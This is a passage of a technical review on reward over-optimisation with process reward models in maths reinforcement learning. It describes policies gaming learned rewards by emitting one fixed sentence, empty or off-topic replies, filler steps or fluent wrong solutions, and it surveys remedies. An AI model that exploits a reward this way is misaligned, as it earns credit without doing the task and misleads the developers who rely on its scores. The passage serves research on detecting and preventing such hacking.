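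Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and would never fall. For it to fall, the errors must be larger or more common among the highest-scoring answers, as in the example at the start of this section. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

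Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of training data can support. They prove, in a simplified model, that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of compared pairs and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The pairs contain at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of n normally distributed rewards is at most about σ√(2 log n) above average. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the bound, allowing more divergence adds risk without raising the bound.

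To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M pairs, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best gain across sample sizes up to 8,192 grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0% and √M 80.3%. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 pairs would raise it by only 40%. They selected or reweighted existing samples and did not train a policy.

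Both studies use a learned model as the "truth", and their prompts are general instructions or a mixture of topics. Over-optimisation can be measured more directly in mathematics, because a program can check the final answers. Cobbe and colleagues found the same rise and fall with checked answers, with their verifier's accuracy beginning to fall beyond 400 samples.

### Step scores under pressure

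In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied increasing pressure to three process reward models for mathematics: two from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the consensus-filtered model described earlier. For the Skywork models, which estimate the chance of success, they used the last step's score as the solution's score. For the Qwen model, which is meant to find the first error, they used the lowest step score.

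In the first tests, which involved no optimisation, the team had GPT-4o change *ProcessBench* solutions or their questions in eight ways. They checked the results automatically and reviewed the unusual cases by hand. Four kinds of change kept the mathematics intact. The others mismatched the question and solution, removed the question, or added an unjustified assumption. The table shows the average change in score for the two larger reward models.

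| Change | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Harmless changes barely affected either model's scores, which is desirable in a reward model. The harmful changes lowered the scores by very different amounts.

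The rest of the paper does not match this table. According to the text, Skywork usually cuts the score by about 0.8 when the question is unrelated, while Qwen's score hardly changes. According to a caption, Qwen also fails to detect false assumptions. Only Qwen's large score change in response to different numbers is reported consistently. The false assumptions are also a doubtful test. In the paper's example, the added text assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20 before continuing with the same calculation. That assumption is unjustified but may not affect the answer, so a small penalty isn't clearly a mistake.

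A separate search for strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions worked very well against the smallest reward model but had little or no success against the other two.

In the most important experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American competition for secondary-school students. The only reward was the process reward model's score. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

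The policy trained on Skywork's scores reached its reward by writing elaborate but wrong solutions. The one trained on Qwen's scores answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is as high as possible.

### How much of the gain was style

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork-trained policy had learned by having its solutions to the 2025 AIME problems reworded without changing the mathematics. If the higher reward came from better reasoning, rewording should not have changed the reward.

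| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of this, or 43%. The paper attributes that share to style and the remaining 57% to content. But accuracy had hardly changed, so the 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either. It could come from anything that rewording preserves, such as the number of steps or the order of the argument.

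The 43% also lacks a control, because the team did not report rewording the starting policy's solutions. If rewording lowers the scores of solutions in general by a few hundredths, part of the 0.169 is not due to training. The earlier tests found only a small drop from rewording, but they used the larger Skywork model and ordinary solutions.

### Whether the models only detect fluency

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models are "fluency detectors" and do not verify reasoning. The Qwen results in their table are hard to reconcile with this, because changing the numbers in a question leaves the solution exactly as fluent, yet Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average. The description fits Skywork better, though its score also fell, by 0.45.

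Qwen had learned to find the first wrong step, and an opening sentence has none, so the collapse to one sentence does not show that Qwen treats fluent text as correct. The problem was using its score as the whole reward, because nothing in that score requires an answer. Giving zero to any solution without a final answer would have blocked this shortcut, but perhaps not others.

The choice of policy also limits what the training runs can show. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3 to 4% means the policy solved about one. On nearly every problem, all the solutions in a group were wrong, and the algorithm learned only from differences between wrong solutions. Group relative policy optimisation magnifies those differences by normalising scores within each group. If four wrong solutions score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14, the normalised values are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for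 the last. A perfect check would produce the same values if one of the four solutions were correct. With four wrong solutions, it would score them all equally and give no training signal.

The runs therefore show that a policy can raise these scores without improving, but the policy had little chance to improve in them. A better test would use problems that the policy solves some of the time, so that the reward model has correct solutions to score highly. Learned rewards have helped in such settings. Uesato and colleagues reduced reasoning errors by training policies on an outcome reward model's scores, and Setlur and colleagues raised accuracy by adding step rewards to final-answer rewards. Still, most training sets contain some problems that the policy never solves, and on those problems training on a learned reward can only reinforce habits that happen to score well.

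### Scoring a solution without its question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran related tests a year earlier in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They removed the question from the reward model's input, replaced it with another, changed its numbers, or cut out part of the solution. Removing the question changed the scores least, while changing its numbers had a large effect, especially on grade-school problems.

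They also measured the effect on best-of-N. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and two Llama-based reward models chose among 8 solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy.

| What the reward model reads | Qwen policy, process model | Llama policy, outcome model | Llama policy, process model |
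|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Solution and an unrelated question | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the reward models kept between 71% and 81% of their gain. Xu and colleagues infer that the models score a solution on whether it is coherent, not on whether it solves the problem. However, the last row shows that the models do use the question when given one. An unrelated question removed the whole gain with the Llama policy and about half of it with the Qwen policy.

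It is also unsurprising that much of the gain remains when the question is removed, because most solutions repeat the numbers they need from the question. For example, a reader can tell that 5x = 6x − 7 does not follow from 5x = 2(3x − 7) without knowing that the problem is about a fraction. A reward model that can score a solution without its question may therefore still be checking the steps properly.

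Such a model would fail to detect a correct solution to a different problem. In the fraction problem, a solution that misreads the denominator as 3x + 7 can reach x = −14 without further error, and the mistake can be found only by checking the solution against the question. A policy optimised against the model could exploit this by replacing a hard problem with an easier one. Liu and colleagues tested something similar on general prompts, using answers to a related but different request. The eight reward models they tested scored the proper answer higher in 47% to 92% of pairs.

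### What a search for exploits can certify

Developers can look for such weaknesses before training by searching for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) sort edits into 25 cells, by five types and five sizes, and keep the most damaging edit in each cell so that the search does not return many versions of the same trick.

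Such a search can support a claim about how common the weaknesses are, but not about how severe the worst one is. If a developer has found and reliably fixed the problems in 24 of the 25 cells, at most 4% of the cells are still exposed, which also limits the average severity. But the remaining cell could contain an exploit of any severity, and a policy trained on the scores might find it. In a simulation where Shihab and Afrin knew every severity, fixing 96% of the cells left one whose severity was 62% of the original maximum.

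A worst-case guarantee also requires knowing how far any possible exploit can be from one already tested, and how quickly the severity can change over that distance. Shihab and Afrin had only rough estimates of these for a real reward model, so they do not claim to have certified it. The 25 cells cover only the types of edit that the researchers thought of.

The search did find a clear weakness in how developers combine step scores. Adding m steps with average score ū to a solution of k steps with average score r̄ changes the mean by

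$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u-\bar r)$$

If a four-step solution has a mean step score of 0.80, adding four steps that score 0.98, such as empty remarks about having checked the work, raises the mean to 0.89 but cannot raise the minimum. On grade-school problems, the search found 44 exploits of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B under the mean and only one under the minimum. On MATH problems the counts were closer, at 41 and 19, but the largest gain was 0.23 under the mean and 0.02 under the minimum. The collapse to one sentence shows that the minimum is not safe in general.

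### Why DeepSeek-R1 used fixed checks

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a policy on mathematics, code and logic with fixed checks of the answer and its format, and no learned reward for reasoning, partly because of concerns about over-optimisation. The paper gives three reasons for rejecting process reward models. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, such a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates training.

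The paper offers little direct evidence for the third reason. It cites Gao and colleagues, whose experiments involved neither mathematics nor step scores. Its own chart of reward hacking is for a different reward model, which scored the helpfulness of general answers. During training, that model's reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, so the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

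*DeepSeek-R1* adds that the rejected methods could still work despite these setbacks. Later in 2025, DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 on grades from a learned proof verifier, and kept updating the verifier as the proof writer improved. The remarks in *DeepSeek-R1* are therefore best read as applying to the reward models available at the time.

### Signs to watch in a training run

No single measurement identifies over-optimisation, because most of the signs also have harmless causes.

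| Measurement | Possible sign of over-optimisation | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and checked accuracy | Reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls | Too few problems to detect an improvement |
| Solution length | Steady growth without better accuracy, or a sudden drop | Harder problems need longer reasoning |
| Number of steps | Many empty steps, or very few steps | A change in formatting |
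| Divergence from the starting policy | A jump, or growth after accuracy has peaked | Ordinary learning |
| Repeated text | The same phrases within a solution or across problems | Standard openings and notation |

The most informative comparison is between reward and checked accuracy. It requires problems with known answers that are kept out of the policy's training, including some the policy can already solve. Using the same problems for every checkpoint makes small changes easier to detect, as it does when comparing reward models.

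If the reward model's scores are meant to be probabilities of correctness, their average should match the policy's accuracy. An average score of 0.80 with an accuracy of 55% means the policy is writing solutions that the reward model overrates. Tracking the scores of wrong solutions separately is also useful. In *H$^2$R* (2026), which combines a score for the reasoning with a check of the answer, 34.2% of wrong responses got high reasoning scores when the reward did not require a correct answer.

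Longer solutions are a warning sign of over-optimisation only when accuracy does not rise with them. The solutions of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only by reinforcement learning, grew steadily longer while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when the same team trained smaller models, the responses also grew longer but became repetitive, and accuracy did not improve meaningfully.

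The interpretation of a change in the number of steps depends on the rule for aggregating step scores. A sum of positive scores favours more steps, and a mean favours padding with easy ones. A minimum or a product favours short solutions that make few claims. A change in the direction the rule favours is a stronger reason to suspect over-optimisation than a change in the opposite direction.

Divergence is useful for comparing checkpoints within one run. Gao and colleagues found that it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when they applied no KL penalty, so growth by itself is normal. A policy can also collapse without a large divergence. If it always writes the same text, its divergence equals the negative natural logarithm of that text's probability under the starting model. For a text the starting model would have written once in a million attempts, the divergence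 is 13.8, which may not stand out in a long training run.

Repeated text reveals such a collapse much sooner. It can be measured as the share of word sequences that occur more than once in a solution, or the share of solutions to a problem that are identical. The second measure also shows when learning has stopped, because if every solution in a group is the same, all the rewards are equal and provide no training signal.

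## Limiting over-optimisation

Developers can limit over-optimisation by changing how they combine step scores into a reward, restricting which decisions depend on the reward model, or training the reward model differently. The methods below mostly target reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing the task.

### Rewards that pay for filler

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of the rewards along a solution, so a harmless step that the reward model scores 0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum even if it does not help. Five such steps total 4.5. Adding ten empty remarks with the same score raises the total to 13.5 but leaves the lowest step score at 0.9.

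In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on a verifiable reward plus step scores from a reward model trained on rollout labels. The policy exploited the step scores by writing long runs of tiny steps, some only a word or an emoji, and one solution's scores totalled 146. Even with a penalty on every step, or with the total divided by length, padded solutions could still score higher than correct ones.

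They tried two remedies, clipping and differencing. Clipping replaces a step's score r_k with min(r_k − η, 0), so a step gets zero reward if it scores above the threshold η and a negative reward if it scores below. Differencing gives step k the reward r_k − r_{k+1}, except that the second-to-last step keeps its own score and the last step gets only the verifiable reward. Leaving out the verifiable reward, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 become rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These add up to the first step's score, 0.9, and would do so however many steps followed.

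| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Verifiable reward only | 30.6% |
| Plus summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Plus clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Plus differenced scores | 30.7% |
| Plus scores clipped, then differenced | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure comes from the first pass through the data, because the policy got worse after that. Clipping and differencing removed the damage, but the best policy solved only 43 more of the 5,000 problems than the policy trained on the verifiable reward alone. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a test of this size cannot reliably detect that difference unless fewer than 5% of the problems are solved by one policy but not the other.

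### Taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with the minimum, which developers already use to choose among finished solutions. In their method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. They implement this by reweighting the scores and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged:

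$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

With T = 0.1, the value they use, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 become about 0.001, 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002. They total 0.203, close to the lowest original score of 0.2. Adding a hundred filler steps that each score 0.9 would raise this total only to 0.26, but would raise the plain sum from 2.8 to 92.8.

The team trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. The policy learned to write out thinking about the problem, which scored well, and to avoid attempting a solution. With the minimum step score, the run stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, using each run's best checkpoint.

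| Policy | Before training | Verifiable reward | Step scores only | Step scores, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone roughly matched the verifiable reward, and runs that used them reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. The combined reward did best, but its five-point lead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B came almost entirely from one test of 40 competition problems, where it solved nine more. On the other four tests, its average lead was 0.6 points.

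Choosing the best checkpoint also hides that every run using only step scores was eventually hacked, in one case at about training step 270. The policies wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step without the later steps as input, so it cannot detect that the solution has already ended. Tiwari and colleagues' policy, which answered every problem with one opening sentence, exploited the same limitation.

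In Cheng and colleagues' main runs, having answers for 10% of the problems prevented this collapse, but it did not prevent every collapse. When they doubled the weight of the step scores, the policy started to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check accepted these solutions, and training collapsed within five updates. Using a detector to mark repetitive solutions as wrong helped little, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

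### Tying step scores to the outcome

The minimum discards most of the step scores. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, keep them all and shift them by the outcome. Every token in a step with score r gets the signal

$$A=\frac{r-0.5}{0.289}+(R-\bar R)$$

R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and R̄ is the average of R over the solutions to the same problem. The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a score uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

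Suppose one solution in four is right. A step that scores 0.9 gets a training signal of +2.13 in the right solution and +1.13 in a wrong one. A wrong outcome lowers the signal but leaves it positive, so a wrong step that the reward model scores too highly still becomes more likely.

On 500 MATH problems, PRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy to 64.4%, compared with 61.2% for final-answer rewards alone and 64.2% for PURE in the team's own run. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 72.0%, 69.8% and 71.4%, respectively. PRPO's lead over PURE amounts to one problem for the smaller model and three for the larger.

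The method depends heavily on where it divides the steps. Ding and colleagues cut at five points where the policy was least certain of its next token, which gave 64.4%. Steps of equal length gave 29.8%, and random cuts gave 2.4%. Both are far below the 49.8% that the untrained model scored with worked examples in its prompt, so including the outcome did not prevent bad step scores from harming the policy.

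In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) subtract the average process score of the wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score, which removes the bonus that wrong solutions receive as a group. They leave the scores of correct solutions unchanged. In their example, a fluent but wrong solution scores 0.736 and the average wrong solution scores 0.643, so the fluent solution's bonus shrinks to 0.093. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the method averaged 74.9% on the 500 MATH problems, against 69.7% for final-answer rewards with twice as many samples per problem.

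According to the paper, this subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise. That would be true if the same amount were subtracted from every solution, but the method subtracts it only from wrong ones. This makes wrong solutions less likely as a group, which is probably why the method helps. But when every solution to a problem is wrong, the process scores are the only signal left.

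### Letting a fixed check decide

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model only on problems where every sampled solution is wrong, from which group relative policy optimisation would otherwise learn nothing. If the samples include both right and wrong answers, training uses only the answer check. It is common for every sample to fail. A policy with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct initially got no right answer on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

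When the gate opens, each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward model.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% |
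| Product of step scores, with the gate | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% |

The gate provides most of the protection. Rewarding the product of step scores had ruined the policy, but adding the gate restored accuracy on these two tests to the same level as the answer check alone. On AMC competition problems, the gated reward reached 25.3% accuracy, compared with 15.1% for the answer check alone.

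The paper's headline improvement of about 20% is the average of the relative gains on six tests, and it comes mostly from AMC, where the score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The average gain is 3.0 percentage points for the small policy and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Dr. GRPO, which corrects the standard algorithm and uses no step scores, did better than VeriGate on the MATH problems, scoring 44.4%.

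Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that their signal does not change if a new habit shifts or rescales the summed scores equally across all solutions to a problem. This rules out one form of hacking, but a habit usually appears in some samples before others, and training then still rewards it. Summing the later scores also brings back the reward for filler. If every solution has four steps that score 0.9, the sums are 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, so training favours the first two steps and discourages the last two, although all four are equally good.

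The reward model's bias remains on the hardest problems, where nothing corrects it. The team scored the trained policies with a second reward model, from *Math-Shepherd*. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.14, compared with 0.03 for a policy trained on the product of step scores, which suggests that VeriGate's policy exploited the first reward model's quirks less. However, under 2% of either policy's answers were correct.

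### Training the reward model against false positives

A process reward model makes a false positive when it gives a wrong step a high score. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that these errors do the most harm, because the optimal policy weights each solution by the exponential of its score divided by β. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and there are ten equally likely solutions, five right ones scored 0.8 and five wrong ones scored 0.2. If the reward model overrates one wrong solution at 1.0, the optimal policy produces that solution about 60% of the time. If it instead underrates one right solution at 0.2, over 99% of the policy's output is still right.

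They make a similar argument for best-of-N with a reward model that only accepts or rejects. If a share p of solutions is right and the model wrongly accepts a share α of the wrong ones, then accuracy with many samples approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the limit is 71%, and more samples cannot raise it. False negatives alone only increase the number of samples needed. In practice, both errors occur, and false negatives then lower the limit too. If the model also rejects half the correct solutions, the limit falls to 56%.

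The training method, PRISM, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of right and wrong next steps that follow the same partial solution. PRM800K supplies about 26,000 such pairs. To create more, PRISM treats later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps because they come too early. In the fraction problem, x = 14 would count as wrong straight after 5x = 2(3x − 7), which could train the model to reject a correct shortcut. Training also discards pairs in which the current model scores the wrong step higher, so it skips the worst false positives.

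Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, PRISM cut the false-positive rate on *PRMBench* from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the false-negative rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged data lowered the false-positive rate only to 67.0%, so the pairwise loss matters. On *ProcessBench*, F1 barely changed for the two easier sources and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench.

With PRISM as its only reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% with the original reward model. Its score on the 500 MATH problems was 15.8%, compared with 14.2%, but its scores on two harder tests were slightly lower. The baseline figures are identical to those in *VeriGate*, where the answer check alone gave 71.1% on GSM8K and 39.8% on MATH. Reducing false positives therefore prevented some of the loss in accuracy, but most of it remained.

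### Training the reward model without labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* takes its training signal from a language model's judgement, without step labels or known answers. The team inserts a plus sign after each step before the supposed first error and a minus sign after the step with the error, then reads the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives to those signs. For solution B, suppose the first three plus signs get probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, and a minus sign at step 4 gets 0.60. The product of these probabilities is about 0.46, and its logarithm is the score for a first error at step 4.

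The model's judgments are more accurate when its input contains several solutions, so the team joins about 13 of them and scores all the proposed error positions at once. Each solution, with its signs, serves as an example for the next, and consistent positions make the later signs easier to predict. Marking every solution as correct, or every first step as wrong, is also consistent, so the team applies a penalty when more than about three quarters of the positions follow such a pattern. The reward model learns to propose positions with a high joint score. Once trained, it scores solutions one at a time.

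The gains over the same language model, judging each solution separately, were larger for the harder *ProcessBench* sources.

| Source of problems | Judge, F1 | Unsupervised reward model, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The team also trained a supervised model from the same base on the same PRM800K solutions, but with the human labels, and used each model to train policies with PURE's minimum. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the supervised model was hacked after about 30 updates, and the policy wrote empty replies. The unsupervised model was hacked after about 100 updates, and the policy wrote one correct opening step and stopped. Neither policy solved any problems, though the paper calls the second failure milder and the text is more sensible. With two mathematics-specialised policies, the unsupervised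 model showed no hacking over the full 532 updates, while the supervised model was hacked by both.

To find the cause, the team trained a third reward model by ordinary supervised learning on labels from the unsupervised one. The policy trained on its scores no longer gave empty replies. Instead, it put its whole solution into a single long step, so the reward model had only one step to score. The form of the hack therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training procedure.

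Adding answers for 10% of the problems did not reliably delay hacking, and in one case hacking began earlier. This conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' results. The size of the false reward may explain the difference. The supervised model gave empty replies a reward of about 0.65. If genuine attempts earned 0.50 from the reward model and the policy were right 70% of the time, checking a tenth of the problems would raise their average reward only to 0.57, still below the reward for empty replies.

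### Whether an objective can prevent hacking

No training objective has yet been shown to prevent hacking by itself. PRISM's policy performed far worse than one trained on the answer check. The unsupervised reward model held up through full training runs with two policies but failed with a third, so its resistance to hacking depends on the policy and perhaps on the length of training. More dependable protection comes from outside the reward model, by limiting the total reward for extra steps and giving priority to the answer check.

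### Whether step rewards beat verifiable rewards

Four of the papers trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested it on the same 500 MATH problems.

| Source | Verifiable reward only | With step rewards as well |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* | 70.0% | 74.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 74.2% | 76.0% |

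Step rewards improved results in every comparison, by 1.8 to 5.2 points. But the scores of the verifiable-reward runs span 13 points, presumably because their training data and settings differ, and the best of them roughly equals two of the results with step rewards. The gain was smallest over the strongest baseline, so some of the reported benefit may come from comparison with a poorly tuned run.

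Step rewards also slow training. In Ding and colleagues' setup, each update took 80.8 seconds with the reward model and 46.8 without it, so a run with verifiable rewards alone could make 1.7 times as many updates in the same time. Some attempts to use step rewards also fail. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that step rewards from prompted judges, rule-based matching and uncertainty measures gave no useful signal with any of three model sizes on a linear algebra dataset and a logic dataset.

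For mathematics problems with known answers, adding step rewards to a verifiable reward probably raises scores by a few points once reward hacking is controlled. All the positive results above come from Qwen policies with at most 7 billion parameters, and none of these papers trained a policy on code.

### An order for trying the remedies

The cheapest and best-supported measures come first:

1. Train on verifiable rewards alone wherever answers or tests exist, and tune that run properly. Without it, nobody can tell whether step rewards help.
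2. Give zero to any solution without a final answer, and cut solutions into steps by a rule that the policy cannot control, so that it cannot hide its work in one long step.
3. Replace the sum of step scores with the minimum.
4. Let the answer check decide whenever it separates the sampled solutions. On problems where they all fail, compare runs with and without the reward model, since its scores are least reliable there.
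5. Track accuracy on held-out problems and save checkpoints often. With the supervised reward model above, some runs collapsed before the first checkpoint, at 50 updates.
6. If hacking persists, change the reward model: retrain it on the policy's latest solutions, as PRIME does, or add the exploits to its training data as wrong solutions. This costs the most, and the policy may simply find another exploit.
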